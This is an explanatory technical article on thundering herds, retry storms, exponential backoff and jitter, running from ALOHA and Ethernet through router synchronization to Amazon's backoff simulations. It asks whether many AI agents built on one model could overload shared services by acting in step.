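# Thundering herds, retry storms and jitter as precedents for synchronized AI agents

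## How identical clients overload a server

A thundering herd is a large number of computer programs that act at the same moment because one event triggered them all. The event can be a server coming back after a fault, the start of a new hour, or the opening of a ticket sale. Each program's request would be harmless by itself, but together the requests exceed what the server can handle. Network and cloud engineers have dealt with the problem for about fifty years, and their best-known remedy is to make each program wait a random length of time before it acts. The problem has become topical again because thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, may run on the same model and react to the same event.

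### A server restarts

A client is a program that requests something over a network, and a server is the program or machine that answers. In this example, 10,000 copies of one phone app are connected to one server. Each copy normally sends a request about once every 100 seconds, so the server receives about 100 requests a second. The server can answer at most 200 a second (its capacity), and excess requests wait in a queue. Each client waits up to 10 seconds for an answer, a limit called the timeout, before it treats the request as failed.

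When the server restarts, every connection drops, and all 10,000 clients reconnect as soon as it is back. This surge is called a thundering herd. The server takes 50 seconds to answer 10,000 requests, so after 10 seconds it has answered only 2,000, and the other 8,000 clients time out.

Most client software retries after a failure, which is sensible because many network faults are brief. Suppose, ignoring the ordinary 100 requests a second, that all 8,000 clients retry at once and keep retrying, and that the server takes requests in order of arrival without checking whether the client is still waiting. The 8,000 new requests queue behind 8,000 old ones that have already expired. By the time the server reaches the new ones, 40 seconds later, they have expired too. Every 10 seconds, another 8,000 requests arrive and the server clears only 2,000, so it runs at full capacity but answers no requests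 in time after the first 10 seconds.

A retry storm is an overload in which clients repeat failed requests, adding load that causes more requests to fail. It is also a metastable failure, meaning an overload that sustains itself after its original cause is gone.

The example is crude, but gentler assumptions give the same result. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second. Its clients send 9.5 a second, time out after 9 seconds and retry at most three times. A burst of 20 requests a second, lasting 200 seconds, filled the queue. The load then fell back to 9.5 a second, and the server would have caught up if clients had not retried. With retries, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. The tipping point comes when the average wait in the queue exceeds the timeout.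 Cutting arrivals to 8 a second let the system recover quickly.

Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, had an incident similar to the running example on 12 September 2025. An internal service that helps authorize requests had become overloaded. Cloudflare (2025) reported that when engineers restarted it, every customer's open dashboard tried to log in again at once, and the service became unstable again. The company added capacity to the service and said it would add random delays to the dashboard's retries.

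### Backoff and jitter

Exponential backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt, usually doubling the wait. Suppose the 8,000 clients that timed out wait 10 seconds after their first failure, then 20, then 40, and so on. The pauses give the server time to clear its queue, so the retry storm does end. But all the clients double their waits together, so they still arrive at the same time, and each time the server answers at most 2,000 of them before the rest time out. By a hand calculation, the last 2,000 clients get their answer more than 22 minutes after the restart, although the requests required only 50 seconds of work.

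Jitter spreads out the times at which clients act, either randomly or by some other rule. If each client picks a random moment in the 200 seconds after the restart, reconnections arrive at about 50 a second. Even with the ordinary 100 a second added, the server stays below its capacity and almost nobody times out. Reconnection finishes in a little more than three minutes, but the average wait is 100 seconds, which is a long time for someone looking at a phone.

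*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, also attributes the often disappointing results of backoff to correlation, since calls that failed together and wait equally long collide again. For scheduled jobs, Amazon computes a delay that differs between machines but is always the same on a given machine, rather than drawing a new random delay each time. Any overload then recurs in a pattern that engineers can recognize. Clients' delays therefore don't have to be unpredictable to spread load, as long as they differ from one another.

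Randomizing retry delays is an old technique, but programmers still leave it out. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examined 113 retry configurations from 23 open-source Python projects and found only one that randomizes its delay. That is a very low rate, though the sample is narrow and the search missed a good deal of hand-written retry code.

### Time, choice and volume

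An overloaded server looks much the same from outside whatever the cause, and people tend to confuse three causes. Synchrony in time means that clients act at the same moment, as after the restart, and the remedy is to spread their actions over time. Synchrony of choice means that clients pick the same option, whether or not they do so at the same moment. If there were five servers and all 10,000 apps preferred the same one, it could be overloaded all day while the other four stood idle. The remedy is to spread clients over the options. Growth in total demand means that there are more requests, however evenly they arrive and however well they spread over the servers, and the remedy is to reduce requests or add capacity.

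These remedies do not substitute for one another. In *What is Backoff For?*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker admits to some guilt about popularizing jitter without explaining its limits. Backoff and jitter flatten a short spike, but if a million people each visit a website about once a day and the site is overloaded for hours, delaying each visit only moves the work to later. Brooker says slowing clients down does reduce the total number of requests when there are only a few clients and each finishes one request before starting the next.

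Retry storms are partly a problem of growth in demand, because they don't require synchrony. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a backend server that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100 new requests a second. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later, raising the load to 10,200. It then rejects 200, and the load rises to 10,300. This would happen even if the requests arrived perfectly evenly. One remedy is a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of normal requests and so limits the extra load whatever its timing.

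Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, three of which were failing 60% of their requests. Clients that retried with backoff and jitter succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for clients that never retried. Jitter spread out the retries, but their volume still lowered the success rate.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that switching to exponential backoff was enough to end a retry storm in their model, which seems to contradict Brooker. Their clients retry forever at a fixed interval, so longer waits reduce the number of requests per unit of time. New demand is also below capacity, at 30 requests per step against 35, so the server can then catch up. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer serving new requests ahead of retries, because this ends the storm without making anyone wait longer.

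Real incidents can combine these causes. At Cloudflare, a bug had made the dashboard send many unnecessary requests (growth in demand) before the restart caused dashboards to send requests at the same time (synchrony in time). The engineers had trouble telling retries from new requests, and Cloudflare said that being able to distinguish them would have made the bug easier to find.

### Why correlation matters more than the average

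A little probability theory shows why a server with plenty of spare capacity on average can still fail. Suppose there are N clients and each acts in a given second with probability p. The expected total is Np. If the clients act independently, the variance of the total, which measures how widely it scatters around that average, is Np(1−p). If they don't, every pair of clients adds a term for its correlation r, which is 0 for independent clients and 1 for clients that always act or abstain together. There are N(N−1) such terms, counting each pair in both directions, and each equals r·p(1−p). So

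Variance of the total = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) derives the formula for AI agents that share a resource, but it holds for any set of clients with the same p and r.

For the phone apps, N = 10,000 and p = 0.01, so the average is 100 requests a second. With r = 0, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10. The capacity of 200 is then ten standard deviations above the average, and the load will practically never reach it. With r = 0.01, the correlation is still so weak that someone comparing the records of two apps would hardly notice it. But the bracket grows from 1 to about 101, which raises the standard deviation to about 100. The average is still 100, so capacity is now only one standard deviation above it.

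How often the server is overloaded depends on the form of the correlation, which the formula does not specify. In one case consistent with these numbers, the clients are independent nearly all the time, but in one second out of 10,000, or about once every three hours, they all act together and the load reaches fifty times capacity. In another, the clients' shared probability of acting drifts up and down, and the load exceeds 200 in roughly one second out of seven, usually by a modest amount. A large queue would absorb much of the modest excess, so it is the rare surge from all the clients at once that starts retry storms. Average load over a day would look the same in both cases and for independent clients.

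The formula for r misses another kind of crowding. Suppose 10,000 clients choose independently among 100 equally good servers, but each has a 50% chance of picking the first server on the list. The correlation is zero, but about 5,000 clients land on that server because p is so high for it. Synchronized choice can therefore come from a bias that all clients share, as well as from clients all switching together.

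### What agents built on one model share

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, covers only systems that work with little supervision, plan their way through complex goals, change things through software tools, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. The ability to act is what matters for crowding. A chatbot that recommends the same restaurant to 10,000 people creates a crowd only if they follow the advice, whereas an agent can make the booking itself.

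Agents built on one model have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to a given text. There are few models to choose from. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Copies of one product usually also have the same default settings and client software. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard mode in Amazon's programming libraries retries with exponential backoff and jitter, so everyone who keeps the default gets that protection, but a bad default spreads just as widely. The agents often also work from the same prompt (the developer's written instructions to the model) and read the same public information, such as a price, a weather forecast or the opening time of a sale.

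Agents differ in other ways. They serve different users with different errands, and they carry different histories of earlier conversations and results. Their response times also vary, so two agents released by the same event may act seconds or minutes apart, which adds some unplanned jitter. A language model's output is normally random too. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and software samples from them, so identical agents with identical prompts can answer differently. Some variation remains even when developers turn sampling off, though they shouldn't rely on it to spread out requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the number of requests a server processes together affects rounding in the arithmetic, which sometimes changes the answer.

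A shared model therefore does not necessarily make agents' behavior correlated. Mori and Johnson point out that agents can all safely follow the same random policy if they draw independently and the probability suits the capacity. They see the danger in agents that reason alike, and nearly deterministically, from the same recent history. Sampling does little to spread out requests when one answer is very likely. If the model gives 99% probability to the seven o'clock table, about 9,900 agents out of 10,000 will ask for it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this, as it found that language models' choices were more alike than people's and that the models were much worse at diverging when divergence was rewarded.

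The same failure has already occurred in the software around AI models. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of systems that switch between model providers, 100 simultaneous switches to a backup provider exceeded its rate limit, and retries at a fixed interval kept exceeding it. Ordinary client code caused this, and the known fix, backoff with jitter, applies directly. When the model itself determines when an agent acts and what it picks, it is less clear whether agents built on one model recreate the failures that engineers know from identical clients, and whether random delays, retry budgets and the other old fixes work for them.

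## Why Ethernet and internet routers add randomness

Engineers first needed random delays on networks where all the machines shared one channel. Unlike a server, the channel had no queue, so when two machines transmitted at the same moment, they garbled each other's messages and both had to try again.

### From ALOHA to Ethernet

In 1968 the University of Hawaii began work on ALOHA, a radio network to link terminals around the islands to a central computer near Honolulu. Abramson (1970), in *The ALOHA System*, described how the terminals would share a single frequency without coordination. Each terminal transmitted a packet, a short block of data, as soon as it had one. The central computer acknowledged every packet that arrived intact, and a terminal that received no acknowledgment sent its packet again. Abramson noted in a footnote that two terminals whose packets have collided must wait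 for different lengths of time before resending, or the packets will collide again.

Abramson also calculated how much traffic the channel could carry. Let T be the time it takes to send one packet, and let G be the average number of packets, new and repeated, that start in a time T. A packet gets through only if no other packet starts less than T before it or less than T after it. If the starting times are independent, the probability of that is e^(−2G), so the average number of successful packets in a time T is

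S = G·e^(−2G)

S is greatest when G is one half, where it equals 1/(2e), or about 18% of what the channel could carry if packets followed one another without gaps. For ALOHA, this meant about 160 active terminals, if each sent a new packet every 30 seconds. Beyond that point, as in a retry storm on a server, more transmissions mean fewer successes, and the failures cause still more transmissions. *ALOHA Packet Broadcasting* (Binder, Abramson and colleagues, 1975) calls the outcome channel saturation, in which retransmissions fill the channel and the number of successful packets falls to zero.

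Binder and colleagues made terminals wait a random time, between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, before retrying. After three failed retries a terminal stopped and notified its user, who had to start it again by hand. This pause gave other terminals' packets time to get through. The group also considered giving each terminal its own fixed interval, a different multiple of the packet time. That would have prevented repeated collisions, but terminals with long intervals would always have waited longer than the others, and on a large network most terminals would have waited unacceptably long.

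Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, applied ALOHA's principle to a kilometer of coaxial cable shared by 100 machines, called stations, at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Unlike ALOHA's terminals, these stations listened before transmitting and waited while another packet was passing. They also stopped as soon as they detected a collision, so a collision wasted little time. But listening also created small thundering herds, because all the stations waiting for a packet to pass began to transmit the moment it ended. They would "pile on together", as Metcalfe and Boggs put it, and choose random delays only after colliding.

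### Backoff step by step

In the 1976 design, a station's average wait doubled after each collision. The *Ethernet Specification* (1980), which Digital, Intel and Xerox published, set exact rules. After a collision, a station waits a random whole number of slots and tries again. A slot is the time needed to send 512 bits, which is long enough for a station to detect any collision. The station picks 0 or 1 before the first retry, a number from 0 to 3 before the second, and a number from 0 to 7 before the third. The range keeps doubling until the tenth retry, when it runs from 0 to 1,023, and then stays the same. If the fifteenth retry (the sixteenth attempt) also collides, the station gives up and reports an error.

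Suppose that two stations have just collided and no third station interferes. They collide again only if they pick the same number.

| Retry | Possible waits, in slots | Chance that this retry collides | Chance that every retry so far has collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 0 to 15 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |

If both stations always waited three slots, they would collide on every attempt until both gave up. Doubling the waits would not help, just as it did not help with the phone apps.

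With only two stations, choosing between 0 and 1 each time would be enough. The range has to grow because there may be many more. If 100 stations collide and each picks 0 or 1, about 50 transmit in each slot and nothing gets through. Metcalfe and Boggs worked out what the stations should aim for. If Q stations have a packet ready, the best policy is for each to transmit in a given slot with probability 1/Q. The chance that exactly one does so, and therefore succeeds, is

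A = (1 − 1/Q)^(Q−1)

This is 1/2 for two stations and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as Q grows. So even with hundreds of stations, fewer than two slots are wasted on average before a station succeeds. A wasted slot took 16 microseconds on their cable, and a packet of about 4,000 bits took more than a millisecond. They calculated that 256 stations that always had something to send would therefore still use the cable at 98% efficiency. With 48-bit packets, efficiency would fall to 37%.

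A station cannot measure Q and can only count how often its own packet has collided. Each collision is a sign that more stations are competing than its current range allows for, so the station doubles the range to crudely correct its estimate of Q. In Ethernet's exponential backoff, the random choice therefore separates the stations, and the growing range adjusts their combined traffic to what the cable can carry.

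The method also relies on every station following it. Metcalfe and Boggs noted that a station could take over the cable by not lengthening its waits, and they had each station's low-level software prevent this. The 1980 specification lets manufacturers add delay but forbids them to reduce the average delay below the standard one.

### Why identical machines need something random

Abramson's footnote reflects a general result. If two machines run the same program without random numbers, start with the same data and receive the same signals, they are in the same state after one step. They therefore do the same thing at the next step, and they stay in matching states for as long as they run. No such program can make one machine transmit while the other waits.

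Dana Angluin proved the classic version of this in 1980. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, presents it for machines in a ring that must choose a leader from among themselves. Without distinct identities the task is impossible, because all the machines are in the same state at every step, so if one declared itself leader they all would. *Symmetry breaking in anonymous networks* credits Angluin with conditions under which the task is impossible on certain networks of nameless machines. It is possible on some others, such as a star-shaped network, where a program can use the fact that the middle machine has more neighbors than the rest.

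Ethernet stations are not strictly identical either, since each has a unique address. Engineers could have used each address to compute a different fixed wait, much as Amazon gives every machine its own constant delay for scheduled jobs. That works for an hourly job because it matters little if one machine always goes last. But Ethernet stations compete over every packet, so fixed waits would create the permanent ranking that the ALOHA engineers wanted to avoid. With random waits, each station is at a disadvantage only some of the time.

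The same result applies to AI agents that share one set of weights. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained agents on a game in which two players score only if they choose different actions. With two actions, the comparison methods that had no structured source of randomness succeeded about half the time, the same rate as tossing coins. When each agent instead drew a random number and showed it to the other, the numbers ranked the two agents, and they succeeded every time. Ethernet stations don't need to exchange their numbers because they can try again, whereas these agents had one attempt. The agents were also networks trained for the game, not language models, which already sample their output but often still make the same choice.

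### The limits of backoff

Random waits separate stations that have collided, but they may not let a channel keep up with a steady supply of new messages. Aldous (1987), in *Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control*, studied an idealized Ethernet with an unlimited number of users who never discard a message. In this model, the rate of successful transmissions eventually falls to zero, however slowly new messages arrive.

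To see why, suppose something has jammed the channel, so that every transmission fails. New messages arrive at an average rate of λ per slot, and we group the waiting messages by how many collisions they have had. In this model, a message with k collisions transmits in any given slot with probability 2^(−k), so it stays in group k for 2^k slots on average. The group grows until it holds about λ·2^k messages, which together make λ·2^k × 2^(−k) = λ transmissions per slot, whatever the value of k. Since group k takes roughly 2^k slots to fill, about log₂ t groups are full after t slots, and the total traffic is about λ·log₂ t, which grows very slowly but without limit. Once several messages are transmitting in nearly every slot, hardly any slot contains exactly one, and the channel stays jammed even if the original cause is removed. Aldous proved that a channel that starts out empty can get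 into this state by chance and never leave it.

How much this matters in practice depends heavily on the load. By a rough calculation, if 0.3 messages arrive per slot, successes stop outnumbering arrivals once six groups are full, which takes about 64 slots of jamming. At 0.01 messages per slot, reaching that point would take about 650 full groups and 2^650 slots, far longer than any network will run.

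Aldous conjectured that no other schedule of waits would do better, as long as the wait depends only on how often a message has collided. Almost forty years later, Goldberg and Lapinskas proved this for every such schedule and every positive arrival rate. Their paper, *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (2026), also recounts the earlier results. One showed that if waits grow more slowly than exponentially, for example as the square of the number of collisions, only finitely many messages ever get through. Another showed that every schedule fails once arrivals reach 0.42 messages per slot. Aldous had expected his own argument to extend to all schedules, but *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (2022) showed that it could not work for broad classes of them. The argument works only if retry traffic stays high once it has built up, and under some schedules the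 channel repeatedly falls almost silent. The 2026 proof covers those schedules too.

The result does not apply to real Ethernet, which breaks two of its assumptions. First, stations discard a packet after 16 collisions, and Goldberg and Lapinskas note that any such limit makes any backoff schedule stable, but loses messages. Second, the original Ethernet had at most 1,024 stations, and each finishes with one packet before starting the next, so at most 1,024 packets can compete at once. Brooker says this is the situation in which slowing clients down reduces the number of requests. Goldberg and Lapinskas say that sharing resources in the cloud is different because the number of competing senders is not fixed.

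The theorem doesn't apply directly to a cloud server, because requests that arrive together don't destroy one another. The server answers some and queues or rejects the rest. But if new work keeps arriving whether or not earlier work has finished, longer random waits can't guarantee recovery there either, so clients also need a rule for giving up.

### Routers that fall into step

On Ethernet, stations waiting for a passing packet to end all started sending at once. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) showed that machines that send messages at the same regular interval can also end up sending them together, even if they start at different times. Floyd and Jacobson studied routers, which forward packets between networks. Many routers of the time sent one another updates at regular intervals so that each knew which destinations the others could reach.

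In 1988 Floyd and Jacobson saw routers synchronize at their laboratory in Berkeley, where each router sent a routing update every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, all the routers were sending at the same time. In May 1992 they sent a thousand test packets from Berkeley to MIT, about one a second, and found that losses recurred every 90 seconds because a group of routers in New England stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large updates. Every 30 seconds during an online audio broadcast that December, listeners lost between 50% and 85% of packets for several seconds. Another type of routing update had the same standard interval.

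Only the 1988 observation shows synchronized routers directly. Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that the routers behind the later losses were synchronized, and a single router could cause regular losses if its updates were large enough. Even in 1988, the routers might have started out nearly synchronized because of the restart. Their main evidence that routers can become synchronized from a random start is therefore a simulation.

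They simulated 20 routers, each of which waited about 121 seconds between updates, with a random variation of up to 0.1 seconds either way. A router took 0.11 seconds to prepare an update and another 0.11 seconds to process one from another router. It restarted its timer only after finishing both tasks, so an update from one router could delay the next update from another.

Suppose router A's timer runs out and router B's runs out 0.05 seconds later. A is still preparing its own update when B's arrives, so it has to process that too, and it finishes 0.22 seconds after it began. B began processing A's update when A started preparing it, then had to prepare its own, and finishes at the same time as A. The two routers, now a cluster, restart their timers together, and the timers will run out at nearly the same time in the next round.

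Clusters grow because a larger cluster has more updates to process in each round. By Floyd and Jacobson's formula, a cluster of ten routers falls about 0.9 seconds further behind the single routers each round, until the next router in the cycle overlaps with it and joins. The larger cluster then drifts faster. In one simulation, 20 routers that started at random times were all in step in just over a day. In another run with the same settings but different random numbers, clusters of up to five formed and broke up, and the routers were still out of step at the end.

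The routers had no common trigger. Their only connection was that each one's work slightly delayed the others. Floyd and Jacobson call this weak coupling and compare it to two pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens observed in the seventeenth century. The clocks hung on the same wall and came to swing in time because each shook the wall very slightly.

### How much randomness is enough

The simulated routers already had some jitter. It was too small, and the formula for how clusters break up shows why. A router leaves a cluster when its timer runs out so early that it finishes its own work before any other member's update arrives. If c is the processing time and each timer varies by up to r either way, the chance that the earliest of n routers gets away in a given round is

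(1 − c/2r)^n

With a processing time c of 0.11 seconds and r = 0.1 seconds, a pair separates in about one round in five, but a cluster of 20 loses a member in about one round in nine million. If r is 1.1 seconds, ten times the processing time, the cluster loses a member in more than one round in three.

The change from disorder to synchrony is abrupt because the number of routers is an exponent in the formula. Floyd and Jacobson estimated that with r at 0.11 seconds, the network went from almost never to almost always synchronized at around nine routers. With r at 0.3 seconds, the change came at around 22. Adding one router could be enough to synchronize a network, so engineers who had tested a smaller one would have had no warning. These thresholds come from a simplified analysis whose predicted times were two or three times longer than those in the simulations. Floyd and Jacobson offer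 the analysis as an explanation of the jump rather than a way to predict where it will occur.

In a middle range of r, the routers take a very long time to fall into or out of step. They tend to stay out of step if they start that way. But if a power cut restarts them all together, they can stay in step long after the power returns, much as a metastable failure persists after its trigger is gone.

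Floyd and Jacobson found that a random variation of at least ten times the processing time breaks up clusters quickly under a wide range of conditions. A variation of half the interval should work under any conditions. For a 120-second timer, that means drawing each wait from between 60 and 180 seconds. For one company's routers, which needed 0.3 seconds to process an update, they recommended a variation of at least one second. The right amount of jitter depends on how strongly the machines delay one another, so judging it only against the interval between messages can be misleading.

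Too little randomness can even help routers synchronize, since small variations first bring two routers close enough to overlap. The 1988 specification for one common type of routing update warned that routers tend to synchronize and suggested adding a small random time to each wait, but it did not say how small. It also suggested, as an alternative, a timer unaffected by how long the work takes. This removes the coupling, but Floyd and Jacobson point out that it also leaves nothing to separate routers that start together.

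Similar machines are the most likely to synchronize. In a star-shaped network, the central router has more updates to process than the others, so each of its rounds takes longer and its timing soon drifts from theirs. When every router has the same number of neighbors, they don't drift apart for this reason. Copies of one AI agent that run at regular intervals are similar in the same way, and if each starts its timer only after finishing its last job, delays at a shared server will shift their schedules too. They would still need to finish at the same time to form clusters as the routers did. A server that answers requests one at a time would tend to space the agents out, while one that stalls and then answers a whole batch at once could synchronize them.

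## Amazon's tests of backoff and jitter

When many clients try to change the same database record at once, one succeeds and only the others have to try again, unlike on Ethernet, where a collision ruins every transmission involved. Since every round completes some work, a good schedule of waits wastes little time and few attempts.

### The 2015 simulation

In *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), Brooker simulated clients that all start at the same time and each write once to the same database row. The clients use optimistic concurrency control. Each client prepares its change without locking the row and checks, just before making the change final, whether another client has changed the row in the meantime. If so, it discards its work and starts again. Hackaday's *Jittery back off to speed up* (2018) points out that this method works well when writes are rare but slows down badly when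 many writers compete.

Brooker measured how long it took for every write to succeed and how many calls the clients made. The two trade off because clients that retry quickly finish sooner but collide more often, which leads to more calls.

The worst case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose N clients stay exactly in step. All N try in the first round and one succeeds, N − 1 try in the second round, and so on, so the total number of calls is

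N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2

For 100 clients, that is 5,050 calls to complete 100 writes. Plain exponential backoff adds time without reducing the number of calls. If the wait starts at 100 milliseconds, doubles each time and stops growing at 2 seconds, the 99 waits between rounds add up to more than three minutes.

Clients can stay this closely in step. A log on the programming site Baeldung shows four clients with plain exponential backoff calling a service in the same millisecond on each retry. Over a real network, varying delays separate clients slightly, but often not enough to prevent another overload. tianpan.co's *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026) describes 100 workers that exceed a service's rate limit together, wait one second and wake within 200 milliseconds of one another. If the service has room for 60, the other 40 fail and retry together.

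### Four ways to choose a wait

Brooker compared plain exponential backoff with three kinds of jitter. Let b be the base wait, c the longest wait allowed (the cap), and n the number of retries a client has already made. Plain exponential backoff gives a wait of

w = min(c, b·2ⁿ)

The examples in the table use a base of 100 milliseconds and a cap of 2,000 milliseconds. For a client's fourth retry, n = 3, so w is 800 milliseconds. random(x, y) means a number drawn uniformly between x and y.

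| Method | Wait | Example for the fourth retry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential backoff | w | Exactly 800 ms |
| Equal jitter | w/2 + random(0, w/2) | 400 to 800 ms, on average 600 |
| Full jitter | random(0, w) | 0 to 800 ms, on average 400 |
| Decorrelated jitter | min(c, random(b, 3 × previous wait)) | 100 to 900 ms, on average 500, if the previous wait was 300 ms |

Decorrelated jitter bases each wait on the client's last one instead of its number of attempts. Below the cap, the next wait is on average half the base plus one and a half times the last wait, so waits tend to grow, but a single low draw shortens them again. The program has to remember the last wait separately for each request. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, from a company that sells a database library, says the company's own version shares one remembered value among all requests, so the waits climb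 across unrelated failures and never reset.

The results of the simulation, with full jitter as the standard of comparison, were as follows.

| Method | Calls | Time until all writes succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate retries, no backoff | About three times as many | About 40% as long |
| Plain exponential backoff | More than any method with jitter | Longer than any method with jitter |
| Equal jitter | Slightly more | Much longer |
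| Full jitter | Fewest | (standard) |
| Decorrelated jitter | Somewhat more | Slightly shorter |

Immediate retries finished fastest because one client succeeds in every round, so the row is never idle. But they produced three times the load, which is a minor problem for one database row in a simulation and a serious one for a server that is already failing. Plain backoff took longer and produced more load than every form of jitter, and Brooker called it the "clear loser".

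Equal jitter did worse than full jitter because it leaves half of each waiting period unused. Suppose 80 clients all have w = 800 milliseconds. With full jitter, one returns every 10 milliseconds on average. With equal jitter, none return for the first 400 milliseconds and then one returns every 5 milliseconds on average, so the clients lose time and collide more. *The default jitter*, a programmer's blog post about the simulation, similarly attributes full jitter's success to a nearly constant rate of requests, with few collisions and little idle time.

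Full jitter makes some waits very short. The same blog post lists a program's waits as 0.5, 0.1, 0.0, 8.0 and 0.8 seconds, when plain backoff would have made the fifth wait 16 seconds. Redisson uses equal jitter by default because an almost immediate retry may reach a database that is still switching to a replacement machine. That is a fair argument for a small number of clients, but Redisson recommends full jitter for a large group at one overloaded service. Jitter doesn't help a single client that has no others to collide with.

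### When the server sets the time

In *Jitter*, Brooker recommends randomness when a system lacks the information to do the right thing. A client that receives an error usually has no information about when the server will have room for its request. The server may have that information, and web servers can include a Retry-After instruction in an error message, such as to retry in 60 seconds.

A Retry-After instruction can itself create a thundering herd. If a server rejects 1,000 clients in the same second and tells each to retry after 60 seconds, all 1,000 return in the same second a minute later. Jitter in the clients' ordinary backoff doesn't help if the server's delay replaces the random wait. One Python retry library, documented in *Function decoration for backoff and retry*, uses full jitter by default, but an example in its documentation turns jitter off to follow Retry-After to the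 second.

Applying full jitter to the 60 seconds would be a mistake, because nearly all the clients would return too early, half of them within 30 seconds. The remedy is to treat the server's number as a minimum and add a random spread on top:

Wait = 60 seconds + random(0, s)

The spread s should be at least the number of waiting clients divided by the rate at which the server can take them. If 1,000 clients are waiting and the server can take 50 a second, s should be at least 20 seconds. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* suggests multiplying a backoff delay by a random factor between 1 and 2, so that no client returns earlier than it would have without jitter. With a Retry-After of 60 seconds, clients would wait 60 to 120 seconds, and the 1,000 clients would return at about 17 a second.

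A client has to guess at s, since it doesn't know how many others received the same message. The server is in a better position and can send different wait times to different clients. Some AWS services return a recommended wait, and Amazon's client libraries add no jitter to it because the service should already have done so. The libraries also cap the wait at five seconds longer than their own backoff would have been. By the documented formula, a client told to wait 60 seconds would therefore wait only five or six seconds before its first retry. The cap protects applications from a faulty instruction, but it also limits how long an overloaded service can make its clients wait.

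### When waiting only postpones the load

The 2015 simulation has a fixed number of clients with one write each, so every success leaves one fewer competitor. On a public website, such as the one in Brooker's example of a million visitors, new requests keep arriving.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 120 new ones a second for ten minutes. Each second, 20 more requests are left waiting to be retried. If no client gives up, 12,000 requests are outstanding after ten minutes, however long or random the waits are. If new requests then fall to 80 a second, the server needs another ten minutes to clear the backlog. Brooker compares such postponed retries to a hidden queue, which can delay recovery after the overload has ended.

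Now suppose the same server has 60 clients, each of which sends a request and waits half a second for the result before sending the next. They also produce 120 requests a second, but if each client pauses for another half second before each request, the rate drops to 60.

Brooker's second simulation, from 2022, tested both situations during a long overload. With a practically unlimited number of clients, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries. With a small number of clients that worked on one request at a time, backoff reduced both retries and new requests. The difference depends on how much work can be in progress at once, so a single program that starts a new thread for every request behaves like an unlimited number of clients. The same would be true of an AI agent that keeps launching other agents without waiting for earlier ones to finish.

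Backoff still helps with a short overload, which Brooker defines as one that lasts roughly as long as clients are willing to wait. For longer overloads, he distinguishes between too many first tries and too many retries. Limiting retries addresses the latter. Too many first tries from an unbounded number of clients are harder to deal with, because a client learns that the server is overloaded only after sending its first request.

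### How retries multiply

Programmers add retries because they work well against occasional faults. Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, gives the example of a service that fails once in 100 calls, where a single retry reduces visible failures to one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. In an overload they are not, because the condition that caused the first failure is usually still there for the second. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

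The damage grows when several layers of a system retry. Google gives an example with three layers above a database: code in the user's browser, a frontend server and a backend server. Each layer retries up to three times, so it can make four attempts in all. If the database is failing, the backend tries it four times for every request from the frontend. The frontend makes up to four requests, which brings the total to 16 attempts on the database. The browser also tries up to four times, so one click can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts.

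The full 64 occur only if every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the database receives an average of

1 + p + p² + … + p⁶³ = (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p)

attempts per click. The table compares this with retries at one layer only.

| Attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer retries | Average attempts, three layers retry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
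| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

At low failure rates the extra layers make no difference, so engineers are unlikely to notice them in normal operation. The attempts multiply only when the database is already close to complete failure. Jitter would spread the 64 attempts over a longer time but would not reduce their number.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. Google recommends the layer directly above the one that is failing. The Amazon Builders' Library also advises retrying at a single point, and notes that if this is the top layer, each retry repeats work that the lower layers already finished. But the layers often belong to different teams, or to a library whose default settings nobody has checked. Redisson's library makes four retries by default, and the company acknowledges that this is too many if the program calling it also retries.

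### Limits on retries and load

A limit on attempts per request keeps a client from retrying forever, but with three attempts per request, a complete failure still nearly triples the load. Google therefore adds a retry budget, which limits a client's retries to 10% of the requests it sends. According to Redisson's summary, this reduces traffic from almost three times the normal level to about 1.1 times. The budget may block retries that would have succeeded, so users see more errors during a moderate fault, but the server gets a chance to recover.

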